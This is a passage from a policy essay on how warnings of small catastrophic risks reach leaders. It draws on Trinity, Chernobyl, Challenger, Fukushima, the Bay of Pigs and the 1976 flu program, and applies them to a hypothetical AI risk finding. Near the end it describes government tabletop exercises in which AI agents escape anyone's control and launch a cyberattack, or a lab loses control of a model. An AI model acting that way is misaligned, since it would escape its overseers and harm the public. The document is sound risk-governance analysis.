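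Hans Bethe, who understood fusion better than anyone else in the group, had meanwhile checked the numbers. Nitrogen nuclei repel each other strongly, so they fuse only at extreme temperatures, and air that hot loses energy as radiation faster than fusion can replace it. In *The Los Alamos Primer*, Serber (1992) remembered the danger as "a question only for a few hours". In a 1991 interview, printed in full in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Bethe said that Teller and Oppenheimer were soon convinced but that Compton never saw the calculation. If so, Compton received the warning without the calculation that answered it, a gap that a closing notice like the one NASA sends about asteroids would have fixed.

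The best-known number in the story, three in a million, is also the least reliable. It comes from the novelist Pearl Buck, writing in a Sunday newspaper supplement in 1959. She said Compton would have stopped the project if the calculated chance of vaporizing the Earth had been higher than that, and that it came out slightly lower. Horgan gives Buck's figure as one in three million, which is nine times smaller. An article in Nautilus questions how much of Buck's interview with Compton took place, because many of his quotations repeat his memoir almost word for word. Bethe thought Buck had completely misunderstood Compton, and wrote that ignition was "not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible".

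If the figure had been real, it would have deserved a president's attention. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone amounts to nearly 7,000 expected deaths. A president could also have removed all of the risk by canceling the test, whereas the leader in the earlier worked example could remove only 1%.

The fullest surviving calculation is LA-602, a Los Alamos report by Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller. They assumed the worst wherever the physics was uncertain, for example by supposing that nitrogen nuclei react at every close collision. Even then, the air lost more energy than it gained at every temperature. The margin shrank as the air got hotter, and at about 100 billion degrees the losses were only about 1.6 times the gains. No bomb then planned could have heated enough air to anywhere near that temperature. The physicists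 concluded that it was "unreasonable to expect" the reaction to spread, but they called for further work because their argument was complex and lacked satisfactory experimental support.

LA-602 is dated August 1946, more than a year after the first test, code-named Trinity, in New Mexico on July 16, 1945. Konopinski and Teller had apparently written an earlier report in 1943, so the physicists had a calculation before the test. But in October 1945 Teller wrote to the physicist Enrico Fermi that the risk had been greater at Trinity than it would be with a hydrogen bomb, because the conclusions in July had rested on longer extrapolations from known facts. Teller was arguing for the hydrogen bomb at the time, so he had a reason to make the older risk look larger.

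### Whether Roosevelt, Stimson or Truman heard of it

In *Daniel Ellsberg on the creation of nuclear doomsday machines* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), Ellsberg said there was no evidence that anyone at a high level in Washington learned of a real chance of ignition. He was "as close to certain as we can be" that Truman did not know. Two pieces of evidence complicate his account.

Serber wrote that Compton talked about the problem and that it "somehow got into a document that went to Washington". Every so often someone there noticed the passage and sent the question back down, and "the thing never was laid to rest". Serber did not identify the document or its readers, who may have been scientific administrators rather than anyone close to the president.

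General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project and reported to Secretary of War Henry Stimson, also knew of the idea that the bomb might ignite the atmosphere. On the night of the test, Fermi offered to take bets on whether it would and, if so, whether it would destroy only New Mexico or the world. In a passage from Garrett Graff's oral history that Slashdot reposted, Groves recalled being "a bit annoyed with Fermi". Nothing in the passage suggests that Groves told Stimson about the idea.

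Ellsberg believed that Fermi seriously put the chance at 10%. Bethe, who knew Fermi well, told Horgan that Fermi did not think ignition was possible and made the offer to relieve the tension. Bethe's version fits better with Fermi's decision to stay and measure the blast by dropping scraps of paper. But Fermi may also have had a serious point. An experimental physicist knows that a calculation can leave something out, as the one for Castle Bravo did nine years later.

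The documents that did reach the top of government do not mention ignition. On April 25, 1945, Stimson gave Truman, who had been president for less than two weeks, a memorandum warning that civilization might be completely destroyed if other countries built and used such weapons. On May 31, Compton, Oppenheimer and Fermi met Stimson and his advisory committee on the bomb. The minutes record their estimates of how powerful future bombs might be but do not mention the air catching fire. Truman's diary for July 25 compares the weapon to a fire prophesied in the Bible, but he wrote that after the test.

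Stimson and Truman were therefore probably never told. No evidence has turned up that Roosevelt was told either, but he died in April 1945 and left few notes on the bomb, so the records are too thin to say more. Any of the three could still have been told in an unrecorded conversation.

The leaders' ignorance of the danger is weaker evidence against ordinary channels than it first appears. By 1945 the leading physicists thought they had disproved the danger, and they turned out to be right. A rule that required them to report every disaster they had considered and rejected would have overwhelmed Roosevelt with reports. But ordinary channels failed to bring leaders the decision about how much checking was enough. The people who had made the calculation, and who wanted the bomb, also judged whether the calculation was safe to rely on, and nobody above them seems to have known that this judgment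 had to be made.

A later warning, made before the 1946 nuclear tests in the Pacific, got further. The physicist Percy Bridgman, who would win the Nobel Prize that year, wrote that an underwater explosion might start a reaction in the sea. He admitted he knew little nuclear physics, and he was mainly afraid that the public would turn against science if the safety argument later proved flimsy. Los Alamos forwarded his letter to Groves, but it isn't clear whether Groves did anything with it.

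### What Hitler heard from Speer

Adolf Hitler, by contrast, apparently did hear that a nuclear reaction might get out of hand, though through a different warning. Speer had passed on Heisenberg's doubt about uranium chain reactions. According to the passage Ord quotes, Hitler expected that scientists would need a long time to set the globe on fire and that he would certainly not live to see it.

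Speer questioned the physicist personally and met Hitler often, so no committee or laboratory director could shelve the message. But it reached Hitler as an open question before anyone in Germany had worked the problem through, with no probability, calculation or plan for answering it. The American physicists had done that work, but the news did not go beyond them.

The evidence does not show that the warning stopped the German bomb. Wiblin suggested to Ellsberg that it was one reason Hitler did not pursue the weapon. Nautilus instead attributes the decision to German scientists' doubts that they could finish a bomb in time to affect the war. Speer's account supports that explanation, since he says his talks with physicists confirmed Hitler's existing view that there was little to gain. Speer also published his account about 25 years after the war, 20 of which he had spent in prison, and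 he had a reputation to repair. No other witness is known to have recorded the conversation.

### The control rods at Chernobyl

The reactor that exploded at Chernobyl on April 26, 1986 had a fault that its designers had known about for more than two years. Operators normally stop a reactor by inserting control rods, which absorb the neutrons that keep the reaction going. In this Soviet design, the RBMK, the rods had graphite sections at their lower ends. When fully withdrawn rods were inserted, the graphite first pushed water out of the bottom of the reactor, which could speed up the reaction for a few seconds. Pressing the emergency shutdown button could therefore cause a power surge.

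In 1983, engineers starting up a new RBMK reactor at Ignalina in Lithuania measured an effect in which inserting the control rods could briefly increase the reactor's power. The institute that had designed the reactor wrote to the other RBMK plants about the fault and said it intended to restrict how far operators could withdraw the rods, but the restrictions did not follow, according to a 1992 report on the Chernobyl accident by the International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, a panel of experts that advises the International Atomic Energy Agency. The group found a widespread belief that the conditions in which the effect mattered would never occur, but they occurred in almost every detail during the test that destroyed the Chernobyl reactor.

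Nobody seems to have estimated the probability of the danger, because the people who knew of it treated that probability as zero. The letter reached the plants' managers, but the operators on duty in April 1986 had no instructions that explained the fault. There is also no record of anyone explaining it to Mikhail Gorbachev, who led the country as Communist Party general secretary, or to Nikolai Ryzhkov, the head of government. Secrecy also kept staff at other plants from learning much about a 1975 accident at the Leningrad plant, which had shown how hard an RBMK was to control at low power.

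A different warning about Chernobyl did reach the Soviet leadership. In February 1979, Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, the Soviet security service, wrote to the party's Central Committee that builders were departing from the design of the plant's second reactor. He listed misplaced columns and damaged waterproofing, and said such faults could lead to accidents. Andropov became leader of the Soviet Union in 1982 and was still in office when the engineers at Ignalina made their measurement. Informers on a building site could see the construction faults he had reported, but only reactor physicists could detect the problem with the rods, and they reported to the institute that had designed them.

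On the day of the Chernobyl explosion, the formal channel quickly delivered false information to the Central Committee. The reactor core was exposed to the open air, but a deputy energy minister sent an urgent report that the explosion had damaged part of the roof, firefighters had put out the fire and staff were cooling the core. He added that health officials saw no need to evacuate the nearby city of Pripyat. The plant's director had relied on radiation meters that could not register high readings, and each official above him repeated the reassuring account. The evacuation began about 36 hours after the explosion.

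According to the record of a July 1986 Politburo meeting, Gorbachev complained that scientists and ministers had told the leadership for 30 years that everything was safe. The complaint was fair, but the party had also rewarded officials for meeting construction targets and punished people who discussed accidents, so everyone who helped a warning reach the leadership would have suffered for it.

### The night before the Challenger launch

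The Challenger disaster involved senior officials at a space agency, and the launch did not need a president's approval. The case therefore tests whether a warning could pass up through three or four levels of one organization, as any finding would have to do before it reached a head of government.

The shuttle's booster rockets came in sections, and rubber O-rings sealed the joints between them. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, the contractor that made the boosters, knew that hot gas had damaged the rings on earlier flights. In July 1985 one of them, Roger Boisjoly, warned in a memo that a failure could cause "a catastrophe of the highest order". Cold weather made the rubber stiff and slow to seal. On January 27, 1986, with a freezing night forecast in Florida, the engineers recommended against launching below 53°F, the lowest temperature at which a shuttle had flown.

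Managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, who were responsible for the boosters, challenged the recommendation in a conference call that evening. One said he was appalled by it. Thiokol's managers asked for a private discussion, in which one executive told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The company then reversed its advice over the engineers' objections. Challenger lifted off the next morning at 36°F and broke apart after 73 seconds, killing all seven people on board.

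The Rogers Commission, which President Reagan appointed to investigate the Challenger accident, found that Marshall's managers had not told the two senior NASA officials who made the launch decision, Arnold Aldrich and Jesse Moore, that Thiokol's engineers had opposed launching. Marshall's director heard about the dispute before the launch, but was told it had been resolved. The commission also found that Marshall tended to keep serious problems internal and try to settle them there instead of passing them on. It thought it highly unlikely that the launch would have gone ahead if the decision-makers had known all the facts.

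The engineers' evidence was stronger than they made it look that night. They had concentrated on the flights with damaged O-rings, which had taken place in both warm and cool weather. The commission also counted the flights without damage, and found that rings had suffered heat damage on all four flights at 63°F or below but on only three of the 20 at 66°F or above. The statisticians Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley (1989) later used the data available before the launch to estimate at least a 13% chance of a catastrophic joint failure at 31°F, compared with about 2% at 60°F.

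Nobody had such a figure on January 27. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, found that NASA's working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at around 1 in 100 per flight, while its managers put it at around 1 in 100,000. The number a leader heard would have depended on who was asked, and a question from the White House would almost certainly have gone to the managers.

### What the Japanese prime minister learned at Fukushima

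Two messages about the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant did not reach leaders as they should have. One was a forecast that the plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had years to report. The other was news of what was happening inside the reactors after an earthquake and tsunami struck on March 11, 2011.

In 2002, a Japanese government panel on earthquakes estimated a 20% chance within 30 years of a great tsunami-causing earthquake somewhere along the trench off the country's northeastern coast, and about 6% for any given stretch of it. In 2008, TEPCO's engineers used the panel's work to calculate that a wave could reach 15.7 meters at Fukushima Daiichi. The plant's defenses were designed for a wave of less than 6 meters, and its main buildings stood about 10 meters above sea level. Executives doubted the panel's method and asked a society of civil engineers to study the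 question further. TEPCO gave the 15.7-meter figure to the nuclear regulator on March 7, 2011, four days before the disaster.

A 6% chance over 30 years is about 1 in 500 per year, twice the probability in the invented AI finding. TEPCO asked for more study, which was the most natural response and not obviously dishonest, since experts did disagree about the panel's method. But the company took no interim measures while it waited, such as moving emergency generators to higher ground. In 2012, the National Diet of Japan's investigation commission reported that both TEPCO and the regulator had known since 2006 that a wave reaching the level of the site could cut off all its electricity. There is no sign that either of them warned a prime minister. The commission blamed the accident largely on a regulator that had grown too close to the companies it supervised.

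Once the Fukushima reactors lost power, Prime Minister Naoto Kan could not get reliable answers, even though he was the first person everyone was supposed to inform. Kan asked the head of the regulator whether he was a nuclear specialist and learned that he had studied economics. On the morning of March 12, the chairman of the Nuclear Safety Commission, a separate advisory body, assured Kan that there would be no hydrogen explosion. That afternoon, a hydrogen explosion blew apart the building around the first reactor. Kan's office saw it on television about an hour later, before TEPCO had explained what had happened. Computer forecasts of where the radiation would spread reached a crisis center in the same building as Kan, but nobody brought them to him.

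Before dawn on March 15, Kan went to TEPCO's headquarters because he believed the company wanted to withdraw all its staff from the plant. He demanded that the staff stay, and he set up a joint command post at the headquarters. The Diet commission later found no evidence that TEPCO had planned a complete withdrawal. An independent commission of private citizens gave Kan more credit for keeping workers at the plant. On either account, he made one of the most important decisions of the crisis based on a telephone message that officials had passed along and perhaps garbled.

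Kan got a much better result when his office asked a precise question. On March 22, it asked Shunsuke Kondo, chairman of the Japan Atomic Energy Commission, what the worst outcome could be. Three days later, Kondo delivered a short document describing a scenario in which another hydrogen explosion would drive workers away, and the fuel stored in pools beside the reactors would then overheat and release its radiation. The government might have to move everyone within 170 kilometers and help people leave from as far away as 250 kilometers, an area that includes Tokyo.

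Kondo's document described what could happen rather than how likely it was, which was probably enough for the purpose. It identified the spent fuel pools as the weak point, and workers later reinforced the most vulnerable one. But it arrived two weeks after the earthquake, when the worst danger had begun to pass, and the government kept it from the public for months. Specialists could produce the estimate within days, but nobody had volunteered it, as was also the case when Ellsberg put his question to the Joint Chiefs in 1961.

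### A channel designed to reach the president

Since 1958, the United States has had a system for getting urgent intelligence to the president. A National Security Council directive of that year defined critical intelligence as information so important that it "may require the immediate attention of the President". An intelligence officer who recognizes such information sends a message labeled CRITIC. The message overrides other network traffic and is meant to reach Washington within ten minutes.

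The design removes several of the obstacles that held back warnings at Chernobyl and Marshall. Staff at a listening post can send the message themselves, so a cautious manager has less opportunity to hold it back. The first report may be incomplete, because analysts are expected to send corrections. The recipients include the White House Situation Room, whose staff are on duty at all hours and know how to reach the president. The sender needs to judge only whether the president *may* need to know.

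The Gulf of Tonkin incident shows the system's main weakness, which is that it can work as designed and still quickly deliver a mistaken report. On August 4, 1964, an American listening post in South Vietnam sent a CRITIC warning that North Vietnamese boats were about to attack two US destroyers. The warning reached the ships and Washington quickly. The crews, already on edge, then reported an attack in the dark, and President Johnson ordered air strikes within the day. Robert Hanyok, a historian at the National Security Agency, concluded in a study the agency declassified in 2005 that there had been no attack. The intercepted messages were probably about salvaging boats damaged in a real clash two days before.

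Slower channels have also worked when the intermediaries had good judgment. On October 15, 1962, CIA analysts identified Soviet missiles in Cuba in spy-plane photographs taken the day before. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, heard that evening and decided not to wake President Kennedy, who had just returned tired from a campaign trip. Bundy thought Kennedy needed sleep more than a few extra hours of worry, and that a late meeting might alert reporters. The warning of possible nuclear war reached Kennedy at breakfast, about 12 hours after it reached Bundy, and few historians think the delay did any harm.

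Both warnings concerned things an enemy was doing or seemed to be doing. A CRITIC about a 1 in 1,000 chance that an American company's product would cause a catastrophe within a year would be an odd use of the system, and its users might object. AI companies can't send one themselves. But the National Security Agency, which runs the network, also tests AI models, so a finding that reached its testers could go quickly to the president if someone decided it belonged on the network.

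### Warnings that nobody investigates

Inquiries follow disasters, so blocked warnings are overrepresented in the record. Suppose that experts notice 1,000 real dangers, that ordinary channels carry warnings about 950 of them to people with the power to act, and that those people prevent 90% of the disasters they hear about and none of the others. There will be 145 disasters, and investigators will find a blocked warning behind 50 of them. Anyone who read only the inquiry reports would think the channels failed about a third of the time, when they failed 5% of the time.

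The Onagawa nuclear plant is one of the successes that rarely appear in such reports. It was closer than Fukushima Daiichi to the center of the 2011 earthquake and faced a wave of about 13 meters. When its owner, a different company from Fukushima's, planned the plant in the late 1960s, an engineer named Yanosuke Hirai argued for building it high above the sea because of a great tsunami in the year 869. Managers accepted the extra expense and built it nearly 15 meters above sea level. The reactors shut down safely, and local people who had lost their homes sheltered in the plant's gymnasium. No one had to take Hirai's warning to a prime minister, because the company could fix the problem itself.

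Hindsight also makes the people who gave warnings look better at predicting accidents than they were. After an accident, investigators search the files for anyone who predicted it, and in a large organization they usually find someone. They don't count the memos that predicted accidents that never happened. Marshall's managers had seen O-ring damage before, and every one of those shuttles had returned safely. This helps explain why the engineers' objection sounded to them like one more worry, though it doesn't excuse them for hiding it.

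Because of these biases, the cases can't be used to estimate how often ordinary channels fail. They are better evidence of how those channels fail, because similar failures occurred in a secretive dictatorship, the American space agency and a Japanese power company.

### Blockages that a law could remove

Warnings most often failed to reach leaders because a specialist believed the danger wasn't real or that someone had dealt with it. The other causes were that companies delayed while they sought more certainty, and that too few people around the leader could understand the message.

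| Case | Where the warning stopped | Main reason | What a legal duty to report might have changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atmospheric ignition | With the scientists and Groves, as far as the records go | The physicists considered the question settled | Little, unless it covered dangers that experts had already dismissed |
| Chernobyl's control rods | With the designers and plant managers | They thought the dangerous conditions would never arise | Little, without a regulator independent of the designers |
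| Challenger's O-rings | With managers at Marshall | They treated the engineers' objection as resolved | A great deal, if it covered unresolved dissent |
| Fukushima's tsunami estimate | At TEPCO until four days before | Executives wanted another study | The regulator could have had the figure nearly three years earlier |
| Fukushima's reactors after March 11 | Between TEPCO, the regulator and Kan's office | Officials lacked information and expertise | Almost nothing |

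A deadline would help most with delay. If Japanese law had required TEPCO to report any estimate above the plant's design limit within 30 days, the company could still have commissioned its study, but the regulator would have known about the figure in 2008. A regulator that compliant might still not have acted on it. A deadline that ran from the first written estimate would also be harder to prolong than Anthropic's 30 days, which begin only when the company has reached a conclusion.

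Challenger is the strongest case for a duty to report disagreement. A simple rule could require anyone who forwards a decision to include the written objections of the specialists who opposed it. Aldrich and Moore would then have seen the engineers' original recommendation next to the company's reversal. In the invented finding, the developer would have to send the estimate of the tester who thinks the danger is far greater, even if managers had settled on 1 in 1,000. Managers could respond by discouraging written objections, so the rule would work best if it were paired with protection for employees who write them.

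A reporting rule cannot make people recognize a danger they believe to be impossible. The designers of Chernobyl's reactor could have truthfully sworn that they had nothing to report. Only a body with the skill and authority to check their reasoning could have changed that, and the Soviet Union had none. For the atmospheric calculation, the second team Ord proposed would have been more useful than a letter to Roosevelt, who could not have judged the physics. A rule also cannot give a prime minister advisers who understand reactors, or make a frightened plant director look for a better radiation meter.

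A duty that binds only the company would also have failed to get the Challenger warning to NASA's leaders. Thiokol told NASA that its engineers objected, but the officials who received the objection kept it from their superiors. The state AI laws leave the same gap, because they set no deadline for an agency to pass an urgent warning to the governor.

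## Whether leaders understand and use a warning about a small probability

A warning that reaches a leader makes people safer only if the leader understands it and responds sensibly. John F. Kennedy, Gerald Ford and Franklin Roosevelt each heard from experts about an uncertain outcome in time to act. Kennedy misread the odds, and Ford never received an estimate of them. Roosevelt was warned about a possible weapon and started research that helped to produce one.

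### Kennedy and the "fair chance"

In early 1961 the CIA was preparing to land about 1,000 exiles in Cuba to overthrow Fidel Castro. Kennedy, who had just taken office, asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff to evaluate the plan. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) reports that the chiefs privately put the probability of success at about 30%. In writing, they gave the plan "a fair chance". Brigadier General David Gray, who wrote the report, later said he had expected readers to take this as "not too good". Kennedy thought it meant the odds were favorable. In April, Castro's forces defeated the landing at the Bay of Pigs within three days and captured most of the invaders.

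*Memorandum From the Joint Chiefs of Staff to Secretary of Defense McNamara*, printed in full in Foreign Relations of the United States, lists many other doubts before giving the "fair chance" assessment at the end. The chiefs wrote that ultimate success depended on a sizable popular uprising or substantial reinforcements, and that without either the Cuban army could eventually destroy the beachhead. The exiles had not practiced landing from the sea. The chiefs knew about the force's fighting ability only from second- and third-hand reports, so they wanted a team of officers to inspect it.

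The chiefs addressed the report to the defense secretary, Robert McNamara, and their doubts seem to have faded as the news passed up to Kennedy. On February 8, a few days after they finished it, McGeorge Bundy told Kennedy that "Defense and CIA now feel quite enthusiastic", according to an excerpt from the A-Mark Foundation. Bundy also reported that the State Department was much less enthusiastic, mainly because it feared the political consequences at the United Nations and in Latin America. Kennedy therefore heard that his advisers disagreed, but not that the military expected the plan to fail.

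It is uncertain whether a 30% figure would have stopped Kennedy. Gray gave his explanation in the 1970s, when he already knew the invasion had failed. The "fair chance" also applied to an earlier plan to land near the town of Trinidad, and the CIA later moved the landing to the Bay of Pigs to make the American role less obvious. And a president might accept a 30% chance of removing Castro if he thought failure would do little harm. Bundy reported in his memo that the Pentagon and the CIA expected the exiles, at worst, to escape into the mountains. Kennedy needed a realistic account of what would happen if the invasion failed as much as he needed the probability.

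### Ford and the "unknown" probability

In February 1976 a new influenza virus killed a soldier at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey. It resembled the virus that scientists blamed for the 1918 pandemic. David Sencer, who directed the federal Center for Disease Control (CDC), recommended vaccinating the whole country. A 1978 study by Richard Neustadt, a political scientist, and Harvey Fineberg, a physician, reconstructed what happened next for a new health secretary. Its chapter *Ford Announces* (National Academies Press) recounts the White House meetings.

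Ford's advisers told him on March 22 that a pandemic was "possible" but the probability was "unknown". Theodore Cooper, the assistant secretary for health, refused to put a number on it, though he once offered "one to 99". Cooper and Sencer were proud of refusing, because they thought it unprofessional to present a guess as science. Yet almost every expert Sencer had heard from thought a pandemic was less likely than not, and the advisers could have told Ford so without pretending to be precise.

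Ford looked for disagreement. On March 24 he met a group of scientists in the Cabinet Room and asked for a show of hands on whether to proceed, and every hand went up. He asked for objections and got a long silence. He then offered to wait in the Oval Office for anyone who preferred to speak privately. One of the experts later regretted not telling him that vaccination should wait until the threat was clearly real. Several guests thought the White House had already made the decision and staged the meeting. Meanwhile, specialists at the CDC were telling a CBS reporter that vaccinating everyone was unjustified.

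Ford took the silence for unanimity and announced the program the same day. About 45 million people were vaccinated in ten weeks, and the virus never spread beyond Fort Dix, according to WNYC Studios. The government suspended the program in December after some recipients developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis.

In *Reflections*, another chapter of the study (National Academies Press), Neustadt and Fineberg argue that Sencer's memo combined two decisions with different deadlines. Manufacturers had to order eggs and start making vaccine almost immediately, but nobody had to decide in March whether to inject it into healthy people. Ford could have paid for the vaccine and made its use depend on a clear trigger, such as a second outbreak of a certain size. Instead he committed to a program based on a "possible" pandemic, and because a pandemic remained possible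 all summer, he had no obvious reason to reconsider.

Neustadt and Fineberg think numerical probabilities would have helped mainly by exposing disagreements. An expert who expected a mild pandemic and one who thought a severe pandemic was a remote danger could both vote for vaccination without discovering how differently they saw the risk. If they had written down different probabilities, they would have had to explain why. For experts who won't give numbers, Neustadt and Fineberg recommend asking what evidence would make us change course, and to what. Russell Alexander, one of Sencer's outside advisers, had already asked this question, but he was not invited to the meeting with Ford.

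Hindsight makes Ford look more foolish than he was. If there was a 5% chance of a pandemic that would kill 500,000 Americans, the expected toll was 25,000 deaths. That would easily justify making the vaccine, but not necessarily starting injections before a second outbreak. Skeptical state officials later claimed that they could have vaccinated people within two months if the virus had reappeared, but a pandemic could spread widely in that time.

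### What people hear in "unlikely"

Misunderstandings like Kennedy's are common. In *Verbal probabilities* (2019), Wintle, Fraser and colleagues showed 924 volunteers, mostly Australians, eight sentences from American intelligence reports. The sentences contained terms such as "unlikely" and "very likely", which have numerical ranges under ICD 203, the directive for US intelligence analysts. Some volunteers saw only the words. Others could click on a table of the ranges, hover over the term to see its range, or read the range in brackets beside it. All the volunteers then gave the lowest and highest probability they thought the writers meant.

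The team measured how much each person's range overlapped with the official one. "Very unlikely" officially means 5% to 20%. Someone who answered 1% to 15% would have an overlap of 53%, because the two ranges share 10 of the 19 percentage points they cover together. The average overlap was 32% for people who saw only words and 66% for those who saw numbers in brackets. The table and the hovering display helped little. Readers were least consistent about "unlikely", the word an official would be most tempted to use for a small risk.

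Readers also tend to take "unlikely" to mean "this won't happen". According to the European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*, they still do so when a number follows the word, as in "unlikely (20% chance)", but not when the number comes first. *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes*, a reanalysis of Wintle and colleagues' data, describes another experiment, with 1,202 people, in which numerical ranges alone also did better than words alone. There is therefore little reason to include the word "unlikely" in a warning.

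People either ignore very small probabilities or ignore how small they are. *High Stakes Decision Making* cites a laboratory experiment in which many participants offered nothing for insurance against an unlikely loss, as if the probability were zero. Zeckhauser and Sunstein describe the opposite mistake, "probability neglect", in which people frightened by a vivid danger give up too much to avoid it. A president who hears of a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe could make either mistake. An adviser who wanted a particular response could encourage one of them by choosing how vividly to describe the catastrophe.

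A comparison can help a leader understand a small probability. In *Making Low Probabilities Useful*, Kunreuther, Novemsky and Kahneman (2001) asked people to judge the safety of chemical plants with different small chances of a serious accident. They concluded that people need fairly rich context, such as the risk of dying in a car accident, to tell low probabilities apart. For the invented finding, a briefer could cite the earthquake forecast for the coast near Fukushima, which gave a yearly chance about twice as high. That comparison is accurate but alarming, so the briefer should add one that isn't alarming.

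### Officials who received numbers

Many intelligence professionals worry that putting a number on a guess makes it look scientific and encourages leaders to act rashly. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) tested this in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* with 407 national security officials, most of them American military officers, and 3,017 people recruited online. In the main experiment, participants read about a proposed hostage rescue, a drone strike or military aid to another country. Half saw probabilities as words and half as percentages. They rated their support for acting, and for waiting to gather more information, on seven-point scales.

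The numbers made people more cautious. Among 199 officials who read only the hostage case, average support for the rescue was 5.33 with words and 4.52 with numbers, while support for waiting was 3.14 with words and 4.11 with numbers. The numbers also made the online participants less willing to act. But in the other sample of officials, 208 people who read all three cases, the overall effect on support for acting was only 0.1 points and could easily have been due to chance.

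These results are reassuring about the use of numbers in general, but they don't fully apply to the invented finding. The hostage case gave odds of 50% to 80% that the hostages were where analysts thought they were, and nobody tested odds of 1 in 1,000. No raid begins while a president delays a rescue, but the invented model stays in use during further tests. If leaders are more likely to wait when given numbers, the warning has to explain what the company will do with the model in the meantime.

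But the same study found that when officials estimated probabilities themselves, they were more overconfident with percentages than with words, especially if they were poor estimators to begin with. Training may help. *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025), a study of 1,894 national security officials, found that two minutes of training significantly improved their judgments. A developer could easily give its testers similar training, though nobody knows whether it would work as well for estimates about AI.

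Even a careful estimator loses information by turning a number into a word. In a 2018 study, Friedman and colleagues rounded 888,328 percentage forecasts of world events, made by 1,832 people, to the few categories that intelligence analysts use. The rounded forecasts were consistently less accurate. The invented finding would lose more information than most forecasts, because even the lowest official category, "almost no chance", includes risks 50 times as large.

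ICD 203 also requires analysts to state their confidence in the evidence, but Friedman and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, point out that people struggle to define "confidence". Friedman and Zeckhauser divide it into the reliability of the evidence, the range of opinions that reasonable experts hold, and how much new information might change the estimate. National security professionals in their experiment responded differently to each. For the invented finding, "low confidence" could mean that the tests were poor, that the testers disagreed, or that another month of work would probably settle the matter, and only the last is a good reason to wait.

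*Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers* (Collins and Mandel, 2019) found that words convey an implied recommendation more clearly than they convey a probability, and that numbers do the reverse. "There's a real possibility" sounds like a request to act, whereas "0.1%" doesn't. A developer that uses numbers therefore has to state what it wants the leader to decide. Using numbers may also lose the developer some credibility. When a forecaster gave an event a low probability and it did not happen, as would almost certainly be the case with the invented finding, participants rated the forecaster better for using words than for using numbers.

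### Rehearsals for an AI emergency

Officials have practiced for AI emergencies, though mostly for ones that had already begun. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials who played cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional model from a government-backed developer, to launch large-scale cyberattacks. In the second round, a rival released a similar model that anyone could download and run with few safeguards.

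Without agreed thresholds for a national crisis, the officials spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding. They had no independent way to assess the model, so they relied on what its developer chose to tell them. Acting against the company would also have meant admitting that the government had backed a dangerous product. A real prime minister could have the same reason to doubt a warning about a national champion.

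RAND, the American research institute that took part in the European exercises, has run a larger series in the United States. By October 2025 it had completed 52 sessions using nine scenarios, according to Girven. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four sessions in which participants played the cabinet-level committee that advises the president on national security. They first had to respond to a huge cyberattack of unknown origin. A week later in the game, they learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had caused it. Participants favored incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI. A warning that gave only a probability of "catastrophe" could therefore lead a president's advisers to recommend conflicting responses.

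*Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026), a later report in the series, describes ten more exercises with 119 participants about a pandemic that followed the accidental release of an AI-generated virus. Canada's Privy Council Office, which serves the prime minister, co-hosted a day of AI scenarios in 2025, according to CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios*. An exercise in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* was closer to the invented finding because it began with ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at an AI laboratory.

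An exercise can show what officials want to know, but not how a particular leader would behave, because the organizers choose the scenario, no one risks losing an election, and the RAND sessions in the series last only two hours. A more useful test would give officials a finding of a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe on an ordinary busy day, along with ten other problems, and record whether they acted on the finding.

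### When a warning starts a race

In August 1939, Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt that a nuclear chain reaction might make extremely powerful bombs possible, and that Germany seemed to be supporting the research. The warning succeeded at least in getting a response. Gosling (2010), in *The Manhattan Project*, recounts that the economist Alexander Sachs, a friend of Roosevelt's, presented the letter to him on October 11. Roosevelt was noncommittal and worried about the money, but Sachs persuaded him over breakfast the next morning. By Sachs's account, Roosevelt understood the aim as making sure that the Nazis "don't blow us up".

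Roosevelt set up the uranium committee that month, and Gosling calls his approval the first of many decisions that led to the Manhattan Project. Germany, whose progress had prompted the warning, was little nearer to a bomb at the end of the war than at the beginning. The United States used its bombs on Japan. Einstein later told the chemist Linus Pauling that signing the letter had been a great mistake, but that the danger of a German bomb had given him some justification.

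The large bomb programs of 1941 and 1942 owed more to British calculations and American lobbying than to Einstein's letter, and Einstein could not have known how badly the German effort would go. But Roosevelt's response was natural, because a leader who learns that a dangerous capability is possible may conclude that someone else will get it first.

The same could happen with AI. A president who learns that a model can break into well-defended networks might order the military to develop it further, or might classify the finding to keep it from rivals, which would also keep hospitals and power companies from preparing. In another *Infinite Potential* report, Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) found that participants who saw an advantage in being first to develop artificial general intelligence wanted a more aggressive American response. A commenter on *It is time to start war gaming for AGI*,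 an online forum post, was reluctant to run such exercises with the military for fear that officers would "become excited by capabilities". Neither shows what a real president would do, but the worry is reasonable.

Even a small chance that a warning starts a crash government program could outweigh the warning's benefit. In the earlier cost-benefit example, telling the leader removed 1% of a 1 in 1,000 risk of catastrophe, a reduction of 1 in 100,000. If the program itself added a 1 in 500 chance of catastrophe, a warning with a 1 in 200 chance of starting it would add 1 in 100,000 and cancel the benefit, and any higher chance would make the warning harmful.

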